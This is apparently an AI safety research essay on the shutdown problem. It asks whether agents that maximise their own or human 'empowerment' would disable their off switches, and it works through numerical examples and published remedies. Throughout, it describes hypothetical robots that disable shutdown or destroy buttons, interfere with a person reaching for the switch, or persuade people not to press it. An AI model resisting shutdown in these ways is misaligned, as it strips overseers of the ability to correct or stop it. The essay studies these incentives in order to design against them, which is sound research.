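The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 3 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −3. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 on average, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 1.8. The robot leaves the switch alone because a press would prevent a mistake.

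This reasoning fails if $U$ is the robot's own empowerment. Empowerment is never negative, so $\max(U,0)$ equals $U$, and pressing the off switch can never save the robot from anything worse than being off. Making the robot unsure how much empowerment it will have doesn't help. If the action leads to either 3 bits or 1 bit, both are better than the zero bits it has when off.

The person's decision also doesn't depend on how much empowerment the robot has, so to the robot a press is no different from an accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which treats the person as a source of random presses never has a positive reason to wait. If the chance of a press is 30 per cent, waiting reduces the expected value of a 3-bit action to 2.1 bits.

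The remedy therefore works only if the designer replaces empowerment with the person's interests. Keeping empowerment as a bonus can undo it. Suppose the robot in the example above expects 30 bits in total if it keeps running, and adds them to its objective with weight $\lambda$. Waiting now carries a 40 per cent chance of losing the whole bonus, so its advantage over acting immediately is

$$1.2-12\lambda$$

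Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, the robot bypasses the switch, even though it still cares about the person's interests and is as uncertain about them as before. A designer who wants the robot to both defer to the person and seek empowerment would have to keep the empowerment bonus small compared with the harm that pressing the switch is supposed to prevent.

A robot also has less reason to defer to a person the more mistakes it expects them to make and the more confident it is about the right action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child a large off switch. An empowerment bonus would further weaken a robot's reason to defer.

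### Ranking obedience above empowerment

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the agent's original task but gives it the lowest priority. An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all five standard requirements for corrigibility across a class of problems in which the agent can switch itself off for good, tamper with its own reward or reach states that people consider catastrophic. The proposed agent therefore has five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

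The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, but with gaps between the weights so large that the lower scores can't outweigh the higher ones. The condition on the first weight is

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\,\alpha_5$$

where $\alpha_3$ is the weight on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, $\alpha_5$ the weight on the task, and $B$ the largest value that the task score can take.

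Empowerment fits easily into last place because it has an upper limit, which is 3 bits when there are eight outcomes. If the weights on truthfulness, irreversible effects and empowerment are 20, 15 and 1, waiting for approval needs a weight above 20 + 7.5 + 3 = 30.5. If empowerment were instead a discounted total over time, as in the second robot's case, the limit would be 30 bits and the weight would have to rise accordingly.

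Of the remedies considered here, this one applies most directly to empowerment, because it doesn't depend on what the task score rewards. But it outweighs the aversion to shutdown without removing it, so the aversion can still determine what the agent does when its options tie on the higher-priority scores. For example, the truthfulness score rules out lies, but in Nayebi's one-step model nothing seems to stop an agent from choosing, among several true statements, the one that makes a person least likely to switch it off.

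Nayebi's guarantee also weakens if the agent learns its scores imperfectly or plans badly, because the upper bound on the probability of a violation rises in proportion to those errors. This is a concern when empowerment estimates are learned.

A simpler alternative would be to penalise the robot for disabling its switch. In the second illustration, disabling the switch gains the robot at most 25 bits, even if a press is certain, so a larger penalty would always deter it. But the penalty wouldn't deter the robot from risking breaking the switch. If the penalty were just over 25 bits, an action with a 1 per cent risk of breaking the switch would incur an expected penalty of only about a quarter of a bit.

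*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can express the rule that a machine must never disobey a shutdown command. They conclude that the command needs absolute priority over every other objective. *The Law of Stop* adds that this works only if the surrounding systems can cope when the machine suddenly stops.

### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

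Hudson's method begins by giving the agent a free option to refuse any shutdown request. Once refusing costs nothing, disabling the switch is wasted effort. Hudson then changes the goal so that the agent has no reason to refuse either. Each action earns what it would have been worth if the agent had refused, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1]$$

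Here $a_0$ is the version of the action that refuses a request, $a_1$ is the version that accepts it, and $Q$ is the expected total under the original goal. The agent considers only this immediate reward, not what happens to it later.

The robot in the second illustration gets 30 bits from leaving the switch alone while refusing every request, and 28 from disabling the switch. Under the new goal, it gets $30+\delta$ from leaving the switch alone and accepting requests, so it chooses that option.

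It is less clear whether Hudson's guarantee covers empowerment. The guarantee applies to *basic* goals, which place no value on whether the agent's own goal stays the same. Empowerment qualifies if an update changes only the robot's goal, because channel capacity depends on everything the robot could do, not on its current goal. But Hudson also treats shutdown as a change of goal, and shutdown removes the robot's ability to act as well. If the program represents "off" as a new goal and assigns it zero empowerment, the reward depends on the goal. Hudson excludes goals that value self-preservation for its own sake, and empowerment is close to being such a goal.

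The construction might still work, but only if the designer includes the option to refuse in the empowerment calculation. Otherwise, a working switch with a 10 per cent press rate keeps the empowerment of each state at 2.19 bits, even for a robot that plans to refuse. The transformed goal would then reward disabling the switch, which would be worth about 28 bits in total, compared with 22 for leaving it alone. If the calculation includes refusal, the robot can reliably reach all eight outcomes with the switch working, so it gains nothing by disabling it.

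Hudson tested the method in a small grid world where a task-driven agent had to pass authorised and unauthorised shutdown switches. With the transformed goal, the agent usually disabled only the unauthorised switch and accepted shutdown from the authorised one. Agents trained in other ways almost never did this. The method suits a robot that receives shutdown requests through software and can refuse them, rather than one that is shut down by being unplugged.

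### Indifference to how long the run lasts

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Elliott Thornley's theorem about why agents resist shutdown and his proposal for preventing that resistance. According to the theorem, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen otherwise. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.

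Thorstad replies that a shutdown request is new evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about people's preferences has a reason to comply even if it would otherwise have preferred to stay on. This is a good reply for agents with such concerns, but an agent that seeks only empowerment has none. It would treat the request mainly as evidence that someone is going to press the switch. If the request raised the second robot's estimate of the press rate from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, the robot would disable the switch instead of leaving it alone.

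Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do as well as possible in a run of 20 steps, and in a run of 50, but doesn't favour the longer one. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents in simple grid worlds learned to do this almost perfectly.

Empowerment creates a problem for this proposal because it depends on what the robot will be able to do in the future. A possible shutdown therefore lowers the robot's score before it happens, which affects comparisons between runs of equal length. In a 20-step run with a live switch and a press rate of 10 per cent, the robot receives 2.19 bits per step, or about 44 in total. If it disables the switch at the start and the run ends after 20 steps for some other reason, it receives 1 bit on the first step and 3 bits on each of the other 19, a total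 of 58. The robot would therefore prefer to disable the switch, even though it doesn't care how long the run lasts.

A designer could fix this by calculating empowerment on the assumption that nobody presses the switch within the horizon. Leaving the switch alone would then give the robot 60 bits of empowerment over 20 steps, while disabling it would still give 58. The fix would need to be adapted for a greedy robot, which compares next states instead of whole runs, but removing the press from its calculation would be enough to leave it no reason to prefer a disabled switch.

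Thorstad's main criticism of the proposal is that it makes agents perform worse. In one example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, which gives the agent time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral one chooses at random between the short and long runs, however many coins the long one offers. Hudson also objects that the approach treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

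This drawback could be especially serious for an empowerment-seeking agent, because designers often want it to keep itself alive. If death ended a run, an agent indifferent to the run's length would have no reason to avoid lava. The designer could prevent this by ending the run only at an authorised shutdown and recording an accidental death as a series of further steps with zero empowerment. The agent would then avoid accidents without trying to avoid being switched off, as long as the program could distinguish an accident from an authorised shutdown.

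### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes reversing the incentive to avoid shutdown by giving an AI system the main goal of switching itself off and the secondary goal of being helpful. The system would run inside a deliberately weak barrier, with the off switch on the other side. If it became capable enough to be dangerous, it could break through and would promptly shut itself down.

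Minimising empowerment might not produce the same behaviour. No state scores lower than "off", but a robot that had locked itself in a cupboard or broken its own sensor could score just as low while still running, perhaps with its motors on. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, likewise warn that minimising empowerment can create perverse incentives, and that empowerment doesn't directly measure an agent's impact on its surroundings. A goal that refers to the off switch itself, as Conitzer's does, avoids this problem.

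### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given an empowerment-seeking agent an off switch it could disable. Salge and Polani's robot could only keep its distance, and the learning agents that avoided death had no way to interfere with a shutdown mechanism.

Leike and colleagues built an environment that would need little change to test whether an empowerment-seeking agent resists being switched off. Their agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. A cell in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of trapping it until the end of the episode, which lasts at most 100 steps. A button elsewhere disables the trap, but pressing it makes the route longer. An agent that maximizes points takes the detour and presses the button. The desired behaviour is to go straight through the corridor and accept the risk.

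Leike and colleagues tested agents with a task reward. An agent that sought its own empowerment would need a different set-up, because reaching the goal ends the episode and would leave the agent with no later empowerment. The experimenter could remove the goal and put a large open area at the far end of the corridor. If the calculations above are right, an agent with a long enough horizon should press the button when the interruption lasts for the rest of the run, but should often not press it when the interruption lasts only a step or two.

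A dummy button that did nothing would be a useful control, since an agent might press any button simply because it produced a visible change. The experimenter could also remove the interruption from the agent's model while leaving it in the world. If the agent still pressed the working button more often than the dummy, it would have some reason other than the predicted loss of empowerment.

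## Agents that maximise human empowerment instead of their own

Most remedies for shutdown aversion leave the machine's own empowerment in its objective and try to outweigh it. A designer could instead remove it and have the machine maximise human empowerment. Salge and Polani's weighted sum included human empowerment, but it also included the robot's own.

Without that term, the machine loses nothing for itself by being switched off. But Salge and Polani expected that, if it planned far enough ahead, it would still protect itself so that it could help people.

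### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell made an informal case for machines that maximise human empowerment in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things as means to those goals, above all power. Cannell argues that people also need power to get whatever they value in the long run, so a machine could serve them without a detailed model of their values.

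Cannell argues that at least one of four claims must be true: instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments, empowerment is useless as a motive for advanced AI, such an AI won't learn models of itself and others, or a selfish AI differs from an altruistic one only in whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three implausible. One commenter pointed out that all four could be false, and the essay doesn't rule this out. For example, measuring someone else's empowerment might be much harder than measuring one's own.

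Cannell expects an altruistic machine to seek power for itself at first, because most long-term plans begin that way. People might therefore be unable to tell it from a selfish machine by what it says or does. Cannell also argues that corrigibility is useful only if a machine starts with the wrong objective. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because people who can't tell which kind of machine they have need an off switch that works on both.

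In the discussion below the essay, Cannell suggested that the machine might eventually hand all its computing resources to people and then have no reason to exist. But it would have a reason to keep running until people could do as well without it.

### The switch as one of the person's options

In an invented example, a person can bring about 16 outcomes with a machine's help and 4 without it. A working off switch adds one more outcome, "machine off".

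| Situation | Outcomes the person can bring about | Human empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine on, switch works | 17 | 4.09 |
| Machine on, switch disabled | 16 | 4 |
| Machine off for good | 4 | 2 |

The machine that maximises the person's empowerment leaves its off switch working, because disabling the switch would reduce that empowerment by 0.09 bits. When a robot maximises its own empowerment instead, an off switch that someone else controls only reduces the robot's empowerment.

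Suppose the person now reaches for the switch. They will have 2 bits of empowerment if the machine lets them press it and 4 if it stops them. A machine that re-evaluates at that moment has a reason to interfere, although just before it had a reason to keep the switch working.

A machine that plans ahead may disable the switch before anyone reaches for it. Suppose it sums human empowerment with a discount factor of 0.9 and expects a press with probability $p$ after each step. The person's total is 40 bits if the machine stays on with the switch disabled, and 20 if it is off. Keeping the switch is worthwhile only if

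$$0.09 > 0.9\,p\,(40-20)$$

so the machine tolerates a press rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 1 in 2,300.

The machine scores highest if the switch works and nobody presses it, so it could leave the switch alone and talk people out of using it. Thorstad quotes Thornley's two requirements for solving the shutdown problem: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. This machine could meet the first requirement but not the second.

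### People who give up options on purpose

The most serious objections to Cannell's essay concern people who choose to have fewer options, as someone does by switching off a useful machine. Charlie Steiner objected that a machine designed to keep a person powerful would work against their using that power, since using it often reduces it. Another commenter gave the examples of tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

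The commenter JenniferRM raised the extreme case of a person who decides to die after centuries of life. Cannell replied that the machine would not want the person to give up, but that the person might by then be powerful enough that its wishes would not matter. JenniferRM answered that if people have to overpower the machine or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, "we're back to corrigibility".

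Cannell conceded that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people value, and proposed using learned human values for the rest. Cannell also argued that any well-aligned machine would prevent suicide, partly because most people would choose relief from their suffering over death if they could. That argument doesn't apply to an off switch, because someone who stops a machine that is making a mistake has no reason to be glad later that it carried on.

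In two experiments mentioned in the essay and its discussion, machines overrode people to preserve those people's options. In *Assistance via Empowerment*, Du and colleagues (2020) gave human pilots a software copilot in a lunar landing game. When the weight on human empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing. Cannell blamed the weight chosen and the game's short horizon, since with limited fuel a safe landing would preserve more options than hovering.

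The other experiment, by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), took place in a grid world where an assistant helped a leader without knowing the leader's goal. With a long horizon, the assistant got out of the way so that the leader could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel, but it blocked the leader's path when the horizon was shorter, because a tunnel offers few options.

Both cases support Cannell's view that a longer horizon helps, at least when the loss of options is temporary. A longer horizon hurts when the shutdown is permanent, because the machine then counts more steps in which the person lacks its help.

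Another commenter described a machine that puts a person in front of a box. The box encrypts the person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be very high because their actions would have enormous influence, but they could not use that influence to get anything they wanted. "Machine off" might be one of the possible outcomes, and it would count towards the person's empowerment even if they had no idea how to produce it.

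### A robot that counts the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a measure that avoids much of this problem. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, the robot estimates the probability $V(g)$ that they would attain it, given what they know and how well they choose. The person's power is

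$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta=2$ makes reliable outcomes count for more than gambles. Sixteen outcomes that a person can choose for certain give 4 bits, the same as empowerment. If the person has to guess which input leads to which of the 16, each probability is 1/16 and their power is −4 bits.

The robot maximises long-term human power "softly", meaning that it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Nothing in its objective refers to its own survival, but Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect its existence and sometimes to refuse "to be destroyed or even paused". They repeat both predictions in a revised version of the proposal.

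They support these predictions with a model of a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button gives the person one more option. In their example, the person has 100 options with the robot's help before counting the buttons, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot expects the person to use each button with a probability of 1 per cent per step. With these values, the robot never enables the destroy button. If the probability of destruction falls to 0.1 per cent, it enables the button only if the person would keep at least 92 of the 100 options without the robot.

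For the pause button, Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot would disable it only if the person had about one option without help. Their own model seems to give a very different figure. Their formulas imply that a person who has paused the robot restarts it at the next step with a probability of 99 per cent, so it spends about 1 per cent of its time paused. In this example, the robot's score at each step is minus one divided by the person's number of options. With both buttons disabled, that is −1/100. With the pause button enabled, the average is

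$$-\left(\frac{0.99}{101}+\frac{0.01}{x+1}\right)$$

which is better only if $x$ is above about 49. The robot would therefore disable even the pause button whenever a pause cost the person more than about half their options. The published threshold appears to come from a formula that leaves out the chance of the person destroying the robot while it is running.

The revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), states the result more cautiously and without numbers. The robot usually disables the destroy button, and it allows pausing unless people use the buttons too often or gain too much from its help. This agrees with the recalculation. In both papers, the results about buttons come from calculations. The 2025 paper also includes a grid-world experiment, but the robot in it had no buttons. In all five runs, that robot learned to fetch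 a key, unlock a door for a person and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) analyse another choice with the same structure as a permanent off switch. The robot can give a person a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person an extra option, but taking it ends nearly all the others. If the person has 100 options, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million.

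Soft maximisation makes the robot's behaviour less predictable. If the person has 10 options without help, leaving the pause button enabled is worth about −1.07 in total and disabling it is worth −1. With the strength of maximisation used in the grid world, a robot choosing between two actions with these values would favour disabling the button by only about 1.4 to 1, so it would leave the button enabled roughly four times in ten. It would also sometimes disable a button that it rated as worth keeping.

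### Making the person's choice stick

In the example with 17 outcomes, the machine interferes because it scores the person's options again after the person has chosen. A designer could instead have it choose a whole policy in advance and count an outcome only if it lasts until the end of the horizon. The person can then reach 17 outcomes if the machine's policy is to obey the switch, but only 16 if its policy is to block the switch, because pressing it would change nothing. The machine therefore chooses to obey, and the conflict disappears as long as it does not reconsider after the person presses the switch.

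Heitzig and Potham's measure calculates a person's chances of reaching their possible goals from what the robot will actually do, so a switch that the robot would block adds nothing to the person's power. But the robot chooses again at every step, and it considers only the person's future power.

Binding commitments could stop the robot from reconsidering. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and the robot doesn't know which. If it does one of them anyway, the person has 0 bits of power. If it waits beside two unlabelled buttons and responds to whichever the person presses, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. If it binds itself to do A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person has 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to bind itself, and the same reasoning could favour a binding promise to switch off on request.

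The robot would make that promise only if it expected the promise to give people more power than a shutdown would take away. Heitzig and Potham prove in the revised version that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that can commit to any policy does best to commit to the one it would have followed anyway. If that policy includes disabling the destroy button, the commitment makes the button permanently useless.

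They also expect the robot to ask for confirmation when a command might be a mistake, and then to obey. If the person makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks once in the revised model and twice in the original. Asking for confirmation would briefly delay a shutdown but would not let the robot refuse it.

A switch that can also turn the machine back on removes the conflict in another way. Suppose the horizon is long enough for the person to press the switch and then choose an outcome. They can reach 16 outcomes with the machine on and 4 with it off. That makes 20 outcomes, or 4.32 bits, whether the machine is on or off now, so the machine gains nothing by interfering with the switch. This only works for interruptions, since a permanent shutdown can't be reversed.

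Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even to minimise human power, so that it has a reason to make people less dependent on it. This assumption could also give it a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose that after a press it believes with probability $f$ that it is faulty and would leave the person with no choices. Staying on is then worth $4(1-f)$ bits to the person, and being off is worth 2, so the machine accepts shutdown if $f$ is above one half. A small background chance of a fault isn't enough for this unless the machine also treats the press as strong evidence that something is wrong.

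This reasoning is close to that of the off-switch game and shares some of its weaknesses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if an agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its switch and learn what it needs before deciding. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) would avoid the calculation by making responsiveness to human control the agent's only goal.

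### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a method related to human empowerment to train a language model to help programmers. At each turn, the programmer can accept the assistant's suggestion, reject it or finish, which ends the episode. The researchers took existing programs and found the longest stretch of upcoming text that was predictable according to a language model. They trained the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

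In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to one that made longer suggestions. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. But it had no way to stop anyone from finishing, and its training never scored what happened afterwards. The study is good evidence that this approach can make an assistant less intrusive, but it doesn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

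Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent, and say that their method does not pose this risk. That claim is reasonable for a system that learns to complete predictable text, but it may not hold for a machine that plans how to maximise human empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's robot, which plans in this way, disables its destroy button.

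### What the machine has to assume

The machine has to identify whose empowerment to maximise. Cannell requires it to recognise the same person in different predicted futures, and leaves open whether it should also serve animals or imaginary beings. One critic worried that it might brainwash people into being more power-hungry. Cannell replied that a machine more capable than people would do better to generate wealth for them directly. This makes brainwashing less useful but doesn't rule it out.

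Heitzig and Potham start with a given list of people, and expect disputes about who counts as human in very large settings. The list also affects who can switch the robot off. Suppose having an off switch raises one operator's options from 16 to 17, while a shutdown would cut each user's options from 16 to 4. If the robot divides one by each person's number of options and tries to keep the sum low, a shutdown harms a single user 51 times as much as having the switch benefits the operator. With 1,000 users the ratio is 51,000, so the robot would accept the switch only if the chance of a press were tiny.

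An agent that maximises human empowerment also has to know what people can actually do. Cannell notes that a simple capacity calculation counts every possible sequence of actions, including the keystrokes that would give someone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. It would also count an off switch that needs a password nobody knows. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a list of possible human goals and a model of how people behave when they have each one. If no goal on the list involves stopping the robot, the switch adds nothing to anyone's power and the robot has no reason to keep it. Heitzig and Potham warn that inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking". Ellis and colleagues' assistant needs only a language model's estimate of what the programmer will type next.

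The proposals also assume very different time horizons. Ellis and colleagues consider only how the programmer's next piece of text affects the text that follows. Cannell's argument that empowerment serves almost any goal holds only for agents that give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. Heitzig and Potham use one discount factor for how patiently people pursue their goals and another for how much weight the robot gives to future human power.

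With a long horizon, the press rate the machine tolerates depends heavily on its predictions about life after shutdown. In the example with 17 outcomes and a discount factor of 0.99, the machine tolerated a press rate of only 1 in 2,300, because it predicted that people would go without its help forever. If it predicted that they would find a replacement within ten steps, it would tolerate about 1 in 220.
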